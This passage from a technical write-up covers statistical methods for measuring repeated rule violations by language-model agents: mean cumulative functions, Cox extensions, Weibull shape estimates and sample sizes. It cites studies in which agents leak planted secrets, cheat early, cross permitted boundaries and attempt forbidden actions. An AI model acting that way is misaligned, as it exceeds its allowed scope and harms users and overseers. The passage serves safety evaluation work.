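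An analysis that stops at the first violation discards the most data from the riskiest runs. In the earlier example, half of the runs have a constant hazard of 1% per step and the other half have 10%. If 200 such runs all continue to step 20, the low-risk runs produce about 20 violations and the high-risk runs about 200. The analysis uses about 18 of the 20 violations in the low-risk runs but only about 88 of the 200 in the high-risk runs.

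Sometimes the first violation is still the right event to study. If a monitor halts the agent at that point, there are no later violations to analyse. If the agent has published a password, publishing it again adds little harm. The first violation may also change the rest of the run, for instance when an agent switches off an access control and never needs to break the rule again. Ozga, Kieser and Rauch (2018), in *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints*, add that the time to the first event measures only the direct effect of a treatment. Later events also reflect the effect of earlier ones. An evaluator should therefore analyse first violations to learn whether a new prompt stops an agent from starting to break rules, and all violations to learn how many the prompt prevents.

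### Deciding what counts as one violation

An agent forbidden to use the internet might download twelve files in twelve consecutive calls. The log then has twelve violations, but the agent probably made one decision. Counting all twelve separately exaggerates the evidence and can reverse the apparent trend.

A workable approach is to merge entries that break the same rule by the same method, with no more than, say, five steps between consecutive entries, and to date the violation at the first entry. A later entry counts as a new violation if the agent has received a message about the rule since the previous one, such as a refusal that cites it, because continuing after that is a new decision. The analyst should choose the maximum gap in advance and then repeat the analysis with other gaps.

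The merging rule refers to the method because the text of the calls can vary. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, shows a task in which the agent wrote the same failing call six times. When the software banned exact repeats, the agent wrote the same call with additions such as fragments of the error message. This was the worst task in the study, and the calls were failures rather than violations, but a rule that merged only identical calls would have counted each variant separately.

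Merging repeated violations into one event is wrong if the aim is to measure harm. Twelve unauthorised payments to twelve suppliers are twelve losses, even if one decision caused them all. The analyst should count every payment but treat the twelve as one cluster when calculating uncertainty.

### The mean cumulative function

The *mean cumulative function* M(t) is the expected number of violations per run up to and including step t. To estimate it, let e(u) be the number of violations at step u and m(u) the number of runs under observation at that step, including those that have already had a violation:

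M̂(t) = Σ e(u)/m(u) over all steps u up to t

Suppose three runs each complete all 20 steps. Run P has violations at steps 2, 5 and 6, run Q has one at step 14, and run R has none.

| Step | Run with a violation | Runs under observation | Increase | Mean cumulative function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | 3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | P | 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | P | 3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 14 | Q | 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

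The estimate at step 20 is 1.33 violations per run. It can exceed 1 because it is an average count, and two thirds of runs have at least one violation. As with the cumulative hazard, a straight line means violations occur at a constant rate, and an upward bend means they become more frequent.

In the example with two kinds of run, the mean cumulative function rises by 0.055 at every step because every run stays in the calculation after a violation. The pooled hazard of a first violation falls from 5.5% at step 1 to 2.3% at step 20.

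Uncertainty has to be estimated from the differences between runs. The three runs have 3, 1 and 0 violations, so the mean is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.88. Treating the four violations as independent would give a standard error of 0.67, which is too small if some runs are riskier than others. Resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if each task has several runs, avoids this problem.

As before, how to treat a run that ends early depends on why it ended. If a step limit had cut off run R at step 10, only two runs would be under observation at step 14, and the estimate would end at 1.5. If R had instead finished its task at step 10, it could not have had any more violations. An operator who wants the average number of violations per job should then keep R in the denominator, which gives 1.33.

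### Three ways to extend the Cox model

Evaluators comparing two prompts or two models usually want a regression. The standard regressions for recurrent events all extend the Cox model and differ mainly in which runs they compare at each violation.

The *Andersen–Gill model* has the same formula as the Cox model, but a run stays in the risk set after a violation. In the start-stop table, run P has four rows, which end at steps 2, 5, 6 and 20. The model assumes that earlier violations affect the risk of the next one only through the covariates. Ozga and colleagues call this a very strong assumption.

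The *Prentice–Williams–Peterson models* give the first violation, the second violation and so on their own baseline hazards. A run is at risk of its second violation only after it has had its first. The *total-time* version compares runs at the same number of steps since the start, and the *gap-time* version compares them at the same number of steps since their previous violation.

The *shared-frailty model* multiplies each run's hazard by an unobserved factor Z that is the same for all violations in that run. Runs can therefore differ in risk, but a violation does not change its run's risk.

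The differences are easiest to see at step 5, when run P has its second violation:

| Model | Runs compared with each other | Assumption about earlier violations | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen–Gill | P, Q and R at step 5 | They do not affect later risk | By what factor does a prompt change the rate of violations? |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | P alone | Risk may depend on their number | By what factor does it change the hazard of the next violation at a given step of the run? |
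| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | P at step 5 and Q at step 17 | Risk may depend on their number, and the clock restarts after each | By what factor does it change the hazard a given number of steps after the last violation? |
| Shared frailty | P, Q and R at step 5, weighted by their estimated Z | They reveal a run's risk but do not change it | By what factor does it change the rate in runs with the same underlying risk? |

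The gap-time model compares P at step 5 with Q at step 17 because each is three steps past its first violation. In the total-time model, P is the only run at step 5 with exactly one earlier violation, so there is no other run to compare it with and the violation adds no information about the covariates. Small risk sets like this are a general weakness of these models. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* (Grant and Julious, 2025) mentions the usual remedy, excluding events beyond a certain number.

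*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes a similar choice for machines. After a *perfect repair*, the machine is as good as new, so only the time since the repair matters. After a *minimal repair*, it is as worn as it was just before the failure, so only its total age matters. An agent's situation after a violation is closer to a minimal repair because it keeps its context, so the total number of steps is the better default clock. Restarting the agent with an empty context after each violation would be closer to a perfect repair.

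Separate baselines do not show that one violation leads to another. In the example with two kinds of run, no run's hazard ever changes, but the hazards at step 11 are very different depending on how many violations a run has already had:

| Earlier violations | Runs, of 200 | Share that are high-risk runs | Hazard at step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 48 | 81% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 20 | 98% | 9.8% |

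In medical studies, the baseline hazard often rises with the number of earlier episodes. *Left-censored recurrent event analysis in epidemiological studies* reports this for falls, sickness absence and hospital stays in heart failure. Some of that rise could come from patients who were always at higher risk, rather than from the earlier episodes themselves. The *conditional frailty model* combines the gap-time model with a frailty term to separate the two explanations, but it needs many runs with several violations each.

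The frailty model makes the same pattern explicit. Sun, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models*, give the risk of a run whose past contains N violations. In the notation used here, when Z has a gamma distribution with variance θ, the average rate at step t is multiplied by

(1 + θN) / (1 + θM(t))

Just before step 14, the mean cumulative function of the three runs is 1. With θ = 1, run P, which has had three violations, has twice the average rate, and runs Q and R each have half the average rate. P's violations are only evidence that its risk was high from the start, and nothing P did raised that risk.

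### Why standard errors have to be robust

The Andersen–Gill model is the most common of the three. The *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data* found it in 50.5% of 301 papers, frailty models in 38.5%, and Prentice–Williams–Peterson models in 13.6%. Its default standard errors are calculated as if every violation were independent evidence, so they are too small when runs differ in risk.

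Zhang and Hattori (2026), in *Event-Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials with Recurrent Events*, discuss a formula for the size of this error. If each run has a constant hazard and all runs last τ steps, the true variance of the estimated effect exceeds the default one by a factor of

1 + τ × (variance of the hazards) / (mean hazard)

For the two kinds of run and 20 steps, the variance of the violation count is 1 + 20 × 0.002025/0.055, or 1.74, times its mean. The default standard error is therefore about a quarter too small, and a nominal 95% interval for a prompt's effect contains the true value only about 86% of the time. The error grows with run length, because longer runs contain more violations that share the same cause.

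*Robust* standard errors correct this by adding up the residuals within each run before calculating the variance, and they leave the estimated rate ratio unchanged. Sun and colleagues note that, with this correction, the Andersen–Gill estimate is valid for the ratio of average rates whatever the correlation between a subject's events. That makes it a good default for comparing prompts, even if one violation leads to another. In R, the analyst adds a cluster term that identifies the run. If each task has several runs, the term should identify the task instead, which also covers the dependence within each run.

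The alternative is to model the clusters. Grant and Julious reanalysed a British trial of reminder letters for children with asthma, in which whole medical practices either received the letters or did not. They gave patients at the same practice a shared frailty, and runs of the same task could share one in the same way.

### The power-law process and its estimate of k

These regressions don't assume a particular shape for the baseline. The *power-law process*, the recurrent-event counterpart of the Weibull model, describes that shape with one number, k. Its rate of violations is (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1), so the expected number of violations by step t is (t/λ)^k. The time to the first violation has a Weibull distribution with the same k.

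The notation again differs between sources. Rigdon and Ma write β for the shape parameter k, whereas *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, writes β for 1 − k. A β of 0.9 means k = 0.9 in the first notation and k = 0.1 in the second.

The estimate needs no search. If a run has a given number of violations by its last step τ, each of them falls at or before step t with probability (t/τ)^k. It follows that ln(τ/t) has an average of 1/k, so with N violations in total the estimate is

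k = N / Σ ln(τ/t), with the sum over all violations

For the three runs, the sum is ln(20/2) + ln(20/5) + ln(20/6) + ln(20/14) = 2.30 + 1.39 + 1.20 + 0.36 = 5.25, so k is 4/5.25 = 0.76. Run R has no violations, so it contributes nothing.

Twice the sum, multiplied by the true k, follows a chi-square distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. For 8 degrees of freedom, 95% of the distribution lies between 2.18 and 17.53. Dividing both numbers by 10.5, which is twice the sum, gives a 95% interval for k of 0.21 to 1.67. This interval includes values of k for which the rate falls steeply, stays flat or clearly rises.

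The estimate is too high on average in small samples. NIST recommends replacing N with N − 1, which lowers it from 0.76 to 0.57. With 100 violations, the correction is 1%. In an example on the NIST page, one machine fails ten times in 1,500 hours, less and less often. The corrected estimate is 0.48, and the interval calculated as above runs from 0.26 to 0.92, so ten events from a single machine can rule out a constant rate when the change is that large.

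Like the Weibull formulas, this one treats time as continuous, so the estimate of k depends on where within a step each violation is dated. In a large log of 20-step runs with a flat hazard, dating each violation to the end of its step gives k = 1.14, which falsely indicates a rising hazard. Dating it to the middle, t − ½, gives 1.02. For the three runs, using the middle lowers k from 0.76 to 0.69. In runs of 1,000 steps the difference is negligible.

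The estimate of k also depends on whether consecutive violations are merged. If run Q had kept using its forbidden method in every call from step 14 to step 20, counting each call separately would give ten violations and k = 1.64, a rising rate. Merging those calls into one violation at step 14 would bring k back to 0.76.

### Why the positions of violations are free of frailty

Repeated violations avoid the false fall in the hazard that selection produces in pooled first violations. Suppose that a run has the hazard Z × h(t), with Z fixed for the whole run, and let H(τ) be the sum of h over the run. The likelihood of violations at steps t₁ to tₙ and no others is

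Zⁿ × h(t₁) × … × h(tₙ) × exp(−Z × H(τ))

The probability of having n violations at any steps is

Zⁿ × H(τ)ⁿ × exp(−Z × H(τ)) / n!

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood of the positions among runs with n violations:

n! × h(t₁) × … × h(tₙ) / H(τ)ⁿ

Z cancels because a riskier run has more violations but does not tend to have them earlier or later than other runs. In the example with two kinds of run, violations are spread evenly over the 20 steps in both kinds, so the estimate of k from all 220 violations is close to 1. Unlike an estimate from first violations, this one requires no assumption about the distribution of Z.

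The formula also handles runs of different lengths, because it compares each violation with the last step of its own run. If easy tasks finish early and have fewer violations, the pooled hazard of first violations rises misleadingly, but this does not affect the positions of violations within each run.

Lindqvist reanalyzes failure times that Frank Proschan published in 1963 for the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. The pooled intervals between failures looked as if the failure rate was falling (p = 0.007), but Proschan found no significant trend within individual aircraft and concluded that each had its own constant rate. Using a power-law rate with a gamma frailty for each aircraft, Lindqvist confirms that the aircraft differed, with an estimated frailty variance of 0.11. Lindqvist also finds that the failure rate rose slightly as each aircraft aged (k = 1.16, p = 0.022),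 a trend that pooling had hidden.

### Three assumptions behind the estimate

Z cancels only if all runs have the same shape h(t) and differ just in level. If the shapes differ, the estimated k is an average that gives the most weight to the runs with the most violations. Suppose half of the tasks have k = 2 and an average of one violation per run, and the other half have k = 0.5 and an average of nine. A large log would give k = 0.54, which means a falling rate, although the rate rises in half of the tasks. Estimating k separately for groups of tasks is a simple way to check for such differences.

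The method also requires that runs continue after a violation and that the violation not affect when they end. If an agent hands in its work immediately after cheating, the violation is always at the last step, and the rate seems to rise. If run Q had ended at step 14, its violation would add nothing to the sum, and k would rise from 0.76 to 0.82. If every run stops at its first violation, all the logarithms are zero and the method provides no information. Evaluators who use this method should therefore let runs continue in a sandbox.

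The assumption most likely to fail is that one violation does not trigger another. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a study of pain crises in sickle cell disease, uses the standard model for triggering, the *Hawkes process*. Each event raises the rate of further events by an amount that fades over time, as when an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Suppose the background hazard is 2% per step, and each violation adds 5 percentage points at the next step, an addition that shrinks by a tenth with each further step. The average rate rises from 2% at step 1 to 3.2% at step 20, so k comes out above 1 even though the background hazard is constant.

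Evidence about errors makes it plausible that one violation by an agent can trigger another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects several relevant results. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, a call that left the usual path was associated with an increase of 22.7 percentage points in the chance that the next call did too, with model and task held constant. Code edits by a GPT-4 agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The second result may partly reflect harder tasks, and both concern mistakes rather than broken rules. Tian and colleagues provide closer evidence, since in their experiment a permitted release made a forbidden one more likely a few items later.

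Lindqvist warns that we cannot really distinguish frailty from dependence on past events using the history of a single process. With many runs, the spacing of violations helps distinguish them. If the rate is flat and violations do not affect each other, two violations in a 20-step run are on average seven steps apart, whatever the run's level of risk. A much shorter average distance suggests triggering, or a cause that lasts for only part of the run, such as a difficult subtask. The merging rule may also be too strict and have split single decisions into several violations.

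### Cumulative violations in agents with memory

No published study seems to have fitted a recurrent-event model to rule violations by language model agents. Bogdanov and colleagues' game could not provide data for one, because a claim ends the run. Two studies from 2026 follow violations over time but do not use such a model.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests whether agents keep track of which files are locked while announcements lock and unlock them. It reports violations at each turn as a share of eligible attempts, which is better than a share of runs when the opportunities to break a rule vary. After the first change to a lock, agents that answered without reasoning violated the rule increasingly often, while the violation rate of reasoning agents stayed low. For files whose lock had never changed, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 12.8% of attempts without reasoning and in at most 0.4%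 with it. Later turns also come after more announcements, so the rise in violations may reflect having more announcements to track rather than the passage of turns.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) study agents that store notes from earlier tasks. They count an event when a judge model rates a response as unsafe, for example because it leaks private information or makes a commitment the agent has no authority to make. They measure time in emails answered. Each email is a separate task, so the sequence of emails corresponds to a whole deployment rather than a single run.

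In a preliminary experiment, an agent with memory and an agent without it each worked through the same 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, in the same order. The plot of cumulative violations for each agent is in effect a mean cumulative function with only one subject, so it has no measure of uncertainty. Both curves rise, and the memoryless agent's curve is lower. The same was true of the other email streams in this comparison.

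A cumulative count can only go up, so its rise alone is not evidence of growing risk. Al-Tawaha and colleagues add that the emails changed as the company approached collapse, with more traffic and more sensitive topics. The widening gap between the curves is also ambiguous. If memory added a constant two violations per 100 emails, the gap would still grow to 37 by the end of the mailbox. Only a gap that widened at an increasing rate would suggest that risk grows as memories accumulate, and changes in the emails could also cause that.

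The main experiment removes this problem by keeping the test messages fixed. For each of eight memory designs, the researchers rebuilt the agent's memory from the first 200 messages, the first 400, and so on. At every checkpoint they gave the agent the same 40 test messages, without storing its answers. They attributed a violation to memory if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer to the same message without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in memory.

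In two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, from a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that keep messages for a long time and search them widely, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that recalls only recent messages. The rates were lower on the Enron emails, but the designs ranked in the same order. Shuffling the messages did not remove the rise for several designs, so the rise comes mainly from the amount of stored content and less from its order of arrival. With 40 test messages, a rate of 30% has a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. One of the two test sets contains only messages that had caused a violation in a pilot run, so its rates do not estimate how often violations happen in practice.

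The judge makes the effect of memory look larger than it is. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 855 pairs of answers:

| Answers | Rated unsafe by the judge | Rated unsafe by a human | Safe answers that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 34% | 21% | 112 of 678 (17%) |
| Without memory | 13% | 10% | 35 of 772 (5%) |

The gap between the two agents is 20 points according to the judge and 11 according to the human labels. Of the 161 violations the judge attributed to memory, the human confirmed 81. The judge did much better on the Enron sample, with two false alarms in 186 pairs, so the mailbox curves are less affected. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every checkpoint and cannot create a trend. Their audit breaks the errors down by data set and type but not by memory size. The judge's false alarms were more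 than three times as common when the agent had a memory, so they could also become more common as the memory fills up.

Another experiment measured violations without a judge. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords in the files of agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms that give an agent lasting access to a user's computer, and counted a violation whenever a string appeared in the agent's output, its files or its tool calls. Before each of 20 programming tasks, they filled the agent's memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work. The violation rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. With so few tasks, the consistent increase is more convincing than any single rate, but all seven combinations used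 the same tasks, so they are not seven independent tests.

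## How many violations it takes to tell a flat hazard from a rising one

The estimate of k from repeated violations is N/Σ ln(τ/t), where N is the number of violations, t is the step of a violation and τ is the last step of its run. A run without a violation adds nothing to N or to the sum. When most runs have no violations, such runs also add almost nothing to the estimate from first violations. The precision of k therefore depends on the number of violations in a log, and the number of runs matters mainly because more runs tend to produce more violations.

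### Deriving the required number

Suppose that every run goes on to step τ unless it breaks a rule, and that few runs do. Under a Weibull hazard, a violation falls at or before step t with probability (t/τ)^k. The quantity x = ln(τ/t) then exceeds any value y with probability e^(−ky), which means that x has an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/k. The average of x over d violations has a standard error of 1/(k√d), which is 1/√d of its mean. The estimate of k is one over that average, so it has the same relative error, and a small relative error in k is an absolute error in ln k:

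SE(ln k) ≈ 1/√d

A two-sided 5% test rejects a flat hazard when the estimate of ln k is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of studies, the true ln k has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting |ln k| equal to 2.80/√d gives

d = 7.85 / (ln k)²

The formula depends only on the absolute value of ln k, so detecting k = 0.67 takes about as many violations as detecting k = 1.5.

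If runs continue until they violate, fewer violations are enough, because the long waits also carry information about the shape. Cohen (1965), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in the Weibull Distribution*, worked out the matrix of second derivatives of the Weibull likelihood for complete and censored samples. Inverting it gives

SE(ln k) = 1 / √(d × (1 + k²V))

V is the variance of ln t over all runs, including clean ones, with each run weighted by t^k. When violations are rare, nearly every run has the same last step, so V is close to zero and the formula reduces to 1/√d. When every run ends in a violation, (t/λ)^k has an exponential distribution, and the weighted variance of its logarithm is π²/6 − 1 = 0.645. The bracket is then π²/6 = 1.645, so 1/1.645 = 0.61 times as many violations suffice as in the rare case.

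| True k | Violations needed, rare case | Violations needed, nearly every run followed to its violation | Violations needed, comparing only the two halves of the run (rare case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 29 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 236 | 144 | 466 |
| 1.1 | 864 | 525 | 1,750 |

The second column is a good guide over a wide range. The number of violations needed is lower than the column shows by 3% if 10% of runs have a violation, 14% if half do, and 31% if 90% do, whatever the value of k. For the eight-run log, with four violations and k = 1.36, the bracket is 1.47 and the standard error of log k is 0.41, which gives an interval for k of roughly 0.6 to 3.0.

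Part of this reduction in the number of violations needed comes from comparing runs of different lengths. If clean runs end early because their tasks were easy, the comparison mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of time, and the analyst should not rely on the extra precision.

### Where the approximation is poor

With few violations, the normal approximation behind 7.85 slightly understates how many it takes to detect a rising hazard. The chi-square distribution that gave the interval for k in the power-law process holds for any number of violations, so it also provides an exact test. Lindqvist (2014) uses this test in the lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* to check whether the rate is flat within each of several processes, which may have different levels of risk. In the slides' example, twice the sum of ln(τ/t) over six events is 8.89, which gives an estimated k of 1.35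 and a p-value of 0.58. With six events, an estimated rise of that size is not evidence that the rate is rising.

The same distribution gives the exact power. To reach 80% power, the test needs 19 violations for k = 2 and 51 for k = 1.5, compared with 17 and 48 from the formula. The corresponding falling hazards, k = 1/2 and k = 2/3, need 16 and 46. The formula is accurate enough for planning, since uncertainty about the violation rate will usually be much larger than these differences.

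Bias is a bigger problem in small samples, where Cohen warns that it can greatly exceed the error from sampling variance. ReliaSoft's *Determining the Sample Size for a Life Test*, a software vendor's guide, reports simulations in which the estimated shape parameter had an average relative bias of 43% with five items, 7% with 20 and 2% with 100. In the rare case, the average bias is 25% with five violations and 5% with 20. The N − 1 correction that NIST recommends removes this bias. Without it, a small log from an agent with a flat hazard tends to produce a k above 1. Cohen also finds that with 50 items, all followed to failure, and a true k of 1, a simple estimate of k would fall between 0.83 and 1.25 about 95% of the time. He therefore argues against abandoning the flat-hazard model on the basis of a single small sample.

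Large departures from a flat hazard are much easier to detect. The early cheating that Salle and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.6 was so extreme that 12 violating runs were more than enough to show that the pooled hazard falls.

Sometimes the aim is to know the hazard at a particular step, for example the last one before a step limit. Meeker, Escobar and Hill (1992), in *Sample Sizes for Estimating the Weibull Hazard Function from Censored Samples*, provide a graph for this purpose, for tests that end at a fixed time. In the rare case, the calculation is short. The standard error of the log hazard at step t is

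√([1 + (1 + k ln(t/τ))²] / d)

With 48 violations, a Weibull shape of k = 1.5 and runs of 20 steps, the 95% interval for the hazard extends a factor of 2.8 either side of the estimate at step 1, 1.3 at step 10 and 1.5 at step 20. The Weibull fit is therefore most reliable in the middle of the run, and its estimate for the first step is mostly extrapolation.

### From violations to runs

The required number of runs is d divided by the share of runs with a violation. For k = 1.5, 48 violations take 4,800 runs if 1% of runs have one, and 48,000 runs if 0.1% do. Rates published in 2026 extend from 62% of runs down to none in 840:

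| Study and condition | Runs with a violation | Runs for k = 1.5 | Runs for k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary*, degraded constraints in ten domains | 62% | 80 | 380 |
| Lee and colleagues, rules in internal documents, with persistence | 43.6% | 110 | 540 |
| *The Missing Boundary*, one cell of its main experiment | 9.3% | 510 | 2,500 |
| Tian and colleagues, Nemotron-3.5 after an ordinary item | 5.5% | 880 | 4,300 |
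| Tian and colleagues, Jais-3-7B after an ordinary item | 0.39% | 12,300 | 60,000 |
| Xu and Wu, two GPT-5.6 models doing office work | 0 in 840, at most 0.36% | at least 13,500 | at least 66,000 |

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) put agents under pressure with a forbidden action available. Its 62% rate comes from a condition with weakened restrictions on the agent's authority. The 9.3% comes from the main experiment's results in Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. Tian and colleagues placed their one restricted item at the same position in every run, so their rates are useful for planning but cannot show whether the hazard is flat or rising. The rates from these papers measure different things and depend heavily on how much the scenario tempts the agent, so an evaluator should use a rate from a pilot study of the actual tasks if possible.

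The first two rows suggest that a benchmark with strong temptations can detect a moderately rising hazard with about a hundred runs. But such a benchmark measures agents under unusual pressure. Deployed agents are more likely to resemble the last two rows, where detecting even k = 1.5 takes more than ten thousand runs.

An easier way to get more events is to count attempts as well as completed violations. In an experiment by Ivanov that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. With three events, we can detect a rising hazard only if k is about 5 or more, but with 23 we can detect a k of about 1.8. Davidovich and colleagues, also cited by Bouke, recorded a blocked action in 33% of 2,051 trials. If those roughly 680 trials were independent and the logs gave the step of each first block, they would be enough to detect a k as small as 1.11. But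 attempts can follow a different trend from completed violations, because an agent that learns where the guard's gaps are might make fewer attempts but complete more of them.

The second way is to make the runs longer. The expected number of violations is proportional to the number of runs and to τ^k. At k = 1.5, doubling the length multiplies violations by 2^1.5, or 2.8, while doubling the number of runs adds the same number of steps but only doubles the violations. If 1% of 20-step runs have a violation, 48 violations take 4,800 runs and 96,000 steps. With 40-step runs, they take about 1,700 runs and 68,000 steps. At k = 0.7, adding runs works better, because doubling the length gives only 1.6 times as many violations. These calculations assume that k stays the same past the old limit and that the tasks keep the agent busy for that long. Longer runs also cover a longer stretch of behaviour,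 which is usually the reason for studying the shape.

Because the violation rate is uncertain beforehand, the evaluator can fix the number of violations and leave the number of runs open. Medical researchers call this an event-driven trial. Zhang and Hattori explain that its main advantage is guaranteed power for a given effect once the study reaches the target count, whatever the violation rate, so a wrong guess about the rate only makes the study longer. If hundreds of agent runs start together and the evaluator stops at the 48th violation, the violations come disproportionately from early steps. The evaluator must either keep the unfinished runs in the analysis as censored runs or let every run in the batch reach its limit.

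### A count of two halves

A simpler test compares the number of violations in the first and second halves of the run. If violations are rare and every run has the same limit, a flat hazard should produce about the same number in each half. With Weibull shape k, the expected share in the second half is 1 − 2^(−k), which is 65% for k = 1.5. Testing whether this share differs from 50% takes about 90 violations, almost twice as many as the Weibull test needs, because the simpler test ignores when within each half a violation occurred.

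Comparing violation counts in the two halves of a run may still be better than estimating k when the log dates violations imprecisely. The Weibull estimate uses ln(τ/t), which changes by 0.69 if a judge dates a violation to step 2 instead of step 1, but by only 0.06 if the error is between steps 15 and 16, so a few misdated early violations can move k noticeably. The counts change only when an error moves a violation across the midpoint. They are also easier to explain to readers who don't know what a shape parameter is. Like k, however, they can miss a pattern in which an agent is careless at both ends of the run, because its violations can split evenly between the halves.

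### Comparing prompts, contexts and agents

The number of violations also governs the power of a Cox model. For a covariate with two values, Schoenfeld's formula, as Zhang and Hattori give it, requires

d = 7.85 / (p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here HR is the hazard ratio and p is the share of runs in one group. With an even split, p(1 − p) is 1/4, and detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes 66 violations, while a ratio of 1.5 takes 191. These are four times the numbers for k = 2 and k = 1.5, respectively. Enough data to compare two prompts is therefore more than enough to test for a trend of similar size.

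For a covariate that changes during the run, p is roughly the share of the risk set that has it when violations occur. If only 10% of the runs at risk have a long context at a typical violation, detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes 182 violations instead of 66. For continuous covariates, the sample-size page of the CBU statistics Wiki refers to a formula by Hsieh and Lavori (2000) that replaces p(1 − p) with the covariate's variance and divides the required number of violations by 1 − R², where R² is the share of that variance the other covariates explain. If other covariates explain 90% of the variation in context length among runs at the same step, the study needs ten times as many violations.

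As with k, the number of runs needed is the number of events needed divided by the share of runs that have an event. The heart-failure trial planned in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* needs 1,156 events for a hazard ratio of about 0.85. Each patient has a 54% chance of an observed event, so the trial needs about 2,140 patients. *Survival Analysis Part III*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, recommends as a rule of thumb at least ten events per covariate in the model, because the coefficients can be biased with fewer.

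Showing that one agent's risk rises faster than another's takes more violations than showing that a single agent's risk rises. The variance of the difference in ln k is 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, so detecting that one k is 1.5 times the other takes 96 violations from each agent. If two agents have 48 violations each and only one shows a significant rise, they may well have the same k.

### Violations from the same task

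All of these numbers assume independent violations. If violations come in clusters, such as repeated runs of one task, the required number grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Correlation within clusters multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In a test of k, m is the number of violations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the positions of two violations in the same cluster. With four violations per task and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so distinguishing k = 1.5 from a flat hazard takes 77 violations instead of 48. In a comparison of rates, m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes.

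Adding a new task almost always helps more than running an old one again, and more runs of the same tasks eventually stop helping. As m grows, the effective number of violations approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ. With 14 tasks and ρ = 0.2, it can't exceed 70, which is enough for k = 1.5 but not for k = 1.2.

Runs of the same task can be strongly correlated. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that in METR's data on task success, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Rule violations can be at least as strongly correlated. In the experiment of Tian and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B released the restricted item in none of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item and in 58 of 1,536 after a look-alike. If the runs were independent and the look-alike had no effect, a split as lopsided as 0 to 58 would have a probability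 of about 10^(−17). The paper's permutation test, which treats whole clusters of runs as the units, gives p = 0.058. The same test gives p = 0.0009 for Qwen3.8-27B, which had 17 violations against none. Qwen's p-value is probably lower because its 17 violations came from more test items than Gemma's 58, which came from a handful.

If an analysis counts every violation in a run, each run is a cluster. Comparing two prompts then requires more violations, by the variance factor that Zhang and Hattori discuss. That factor was 1.74 in the example with two kinds of run, so detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes about 114 violations instead of 66.

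### False alarms and missed violations

Label errors change the calculation in two ways, because a missed violation only removes an event while a false alarm adds a wrong one.

*ScopeBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the permitted scope of a security exercise. Its mechanical check, which looks for a secret string that the agent can obtain only by crossing a boundary, missed 331 of the 558 runs judged to contain a violation. In 46 of the missed runs, the agent found the string but left it out of its answer. Searching the whole log for the string would catch only these runs, because in the other 285 the agent crossed the boundary without finding the string, for instance because the forbidden host blocked the request.

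If such misses are equally common throughout the run, they don't bias k, but they leave fewer violations to estimate it from. A check that finds 227 of 558 violations needs about 2.5 times as many runs as one that finds all of them. Misses do bias k if their rate changes with the step. In this benchmark an agent presumably needs time to obtain the string after crossing the boundary, so a crossing near the step limit is more likely to go undetected, and a rising hazard would look flatter.

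False alarms are more damaging. Suppose that half of all flagged events are false and spread evenly over the run, and the true violations have k = 1.5. The second half then contains 57% of flagged events instead of 65%, and the two-halves test needs about 364 flagged events instead of 90. In general, if a share f is false, the required number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − f)². In the same example, the Weibull test needs roughly 240 flagged events instead of 48, because the fitted k shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2. An error rate of one half is plausible. In the audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a human confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that a judge model had attributed to memory.

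More data does not remove the bias from false alarms that become more frequent as the run goes on. Suppose that true violations occur at a constant rate, that half of all flagged events are false, and that two thirds of the false ones fall in the second half of the run, perhaps because the judge is less accurate on long contexts. The second half then contains 58% of flagged events, the same share that a k of about 1.3 would produce. With 364 flagged events, the expected difference from an even split is 3.2 standard errors, so the evaluator would probably report a rising hazard that does not exist.

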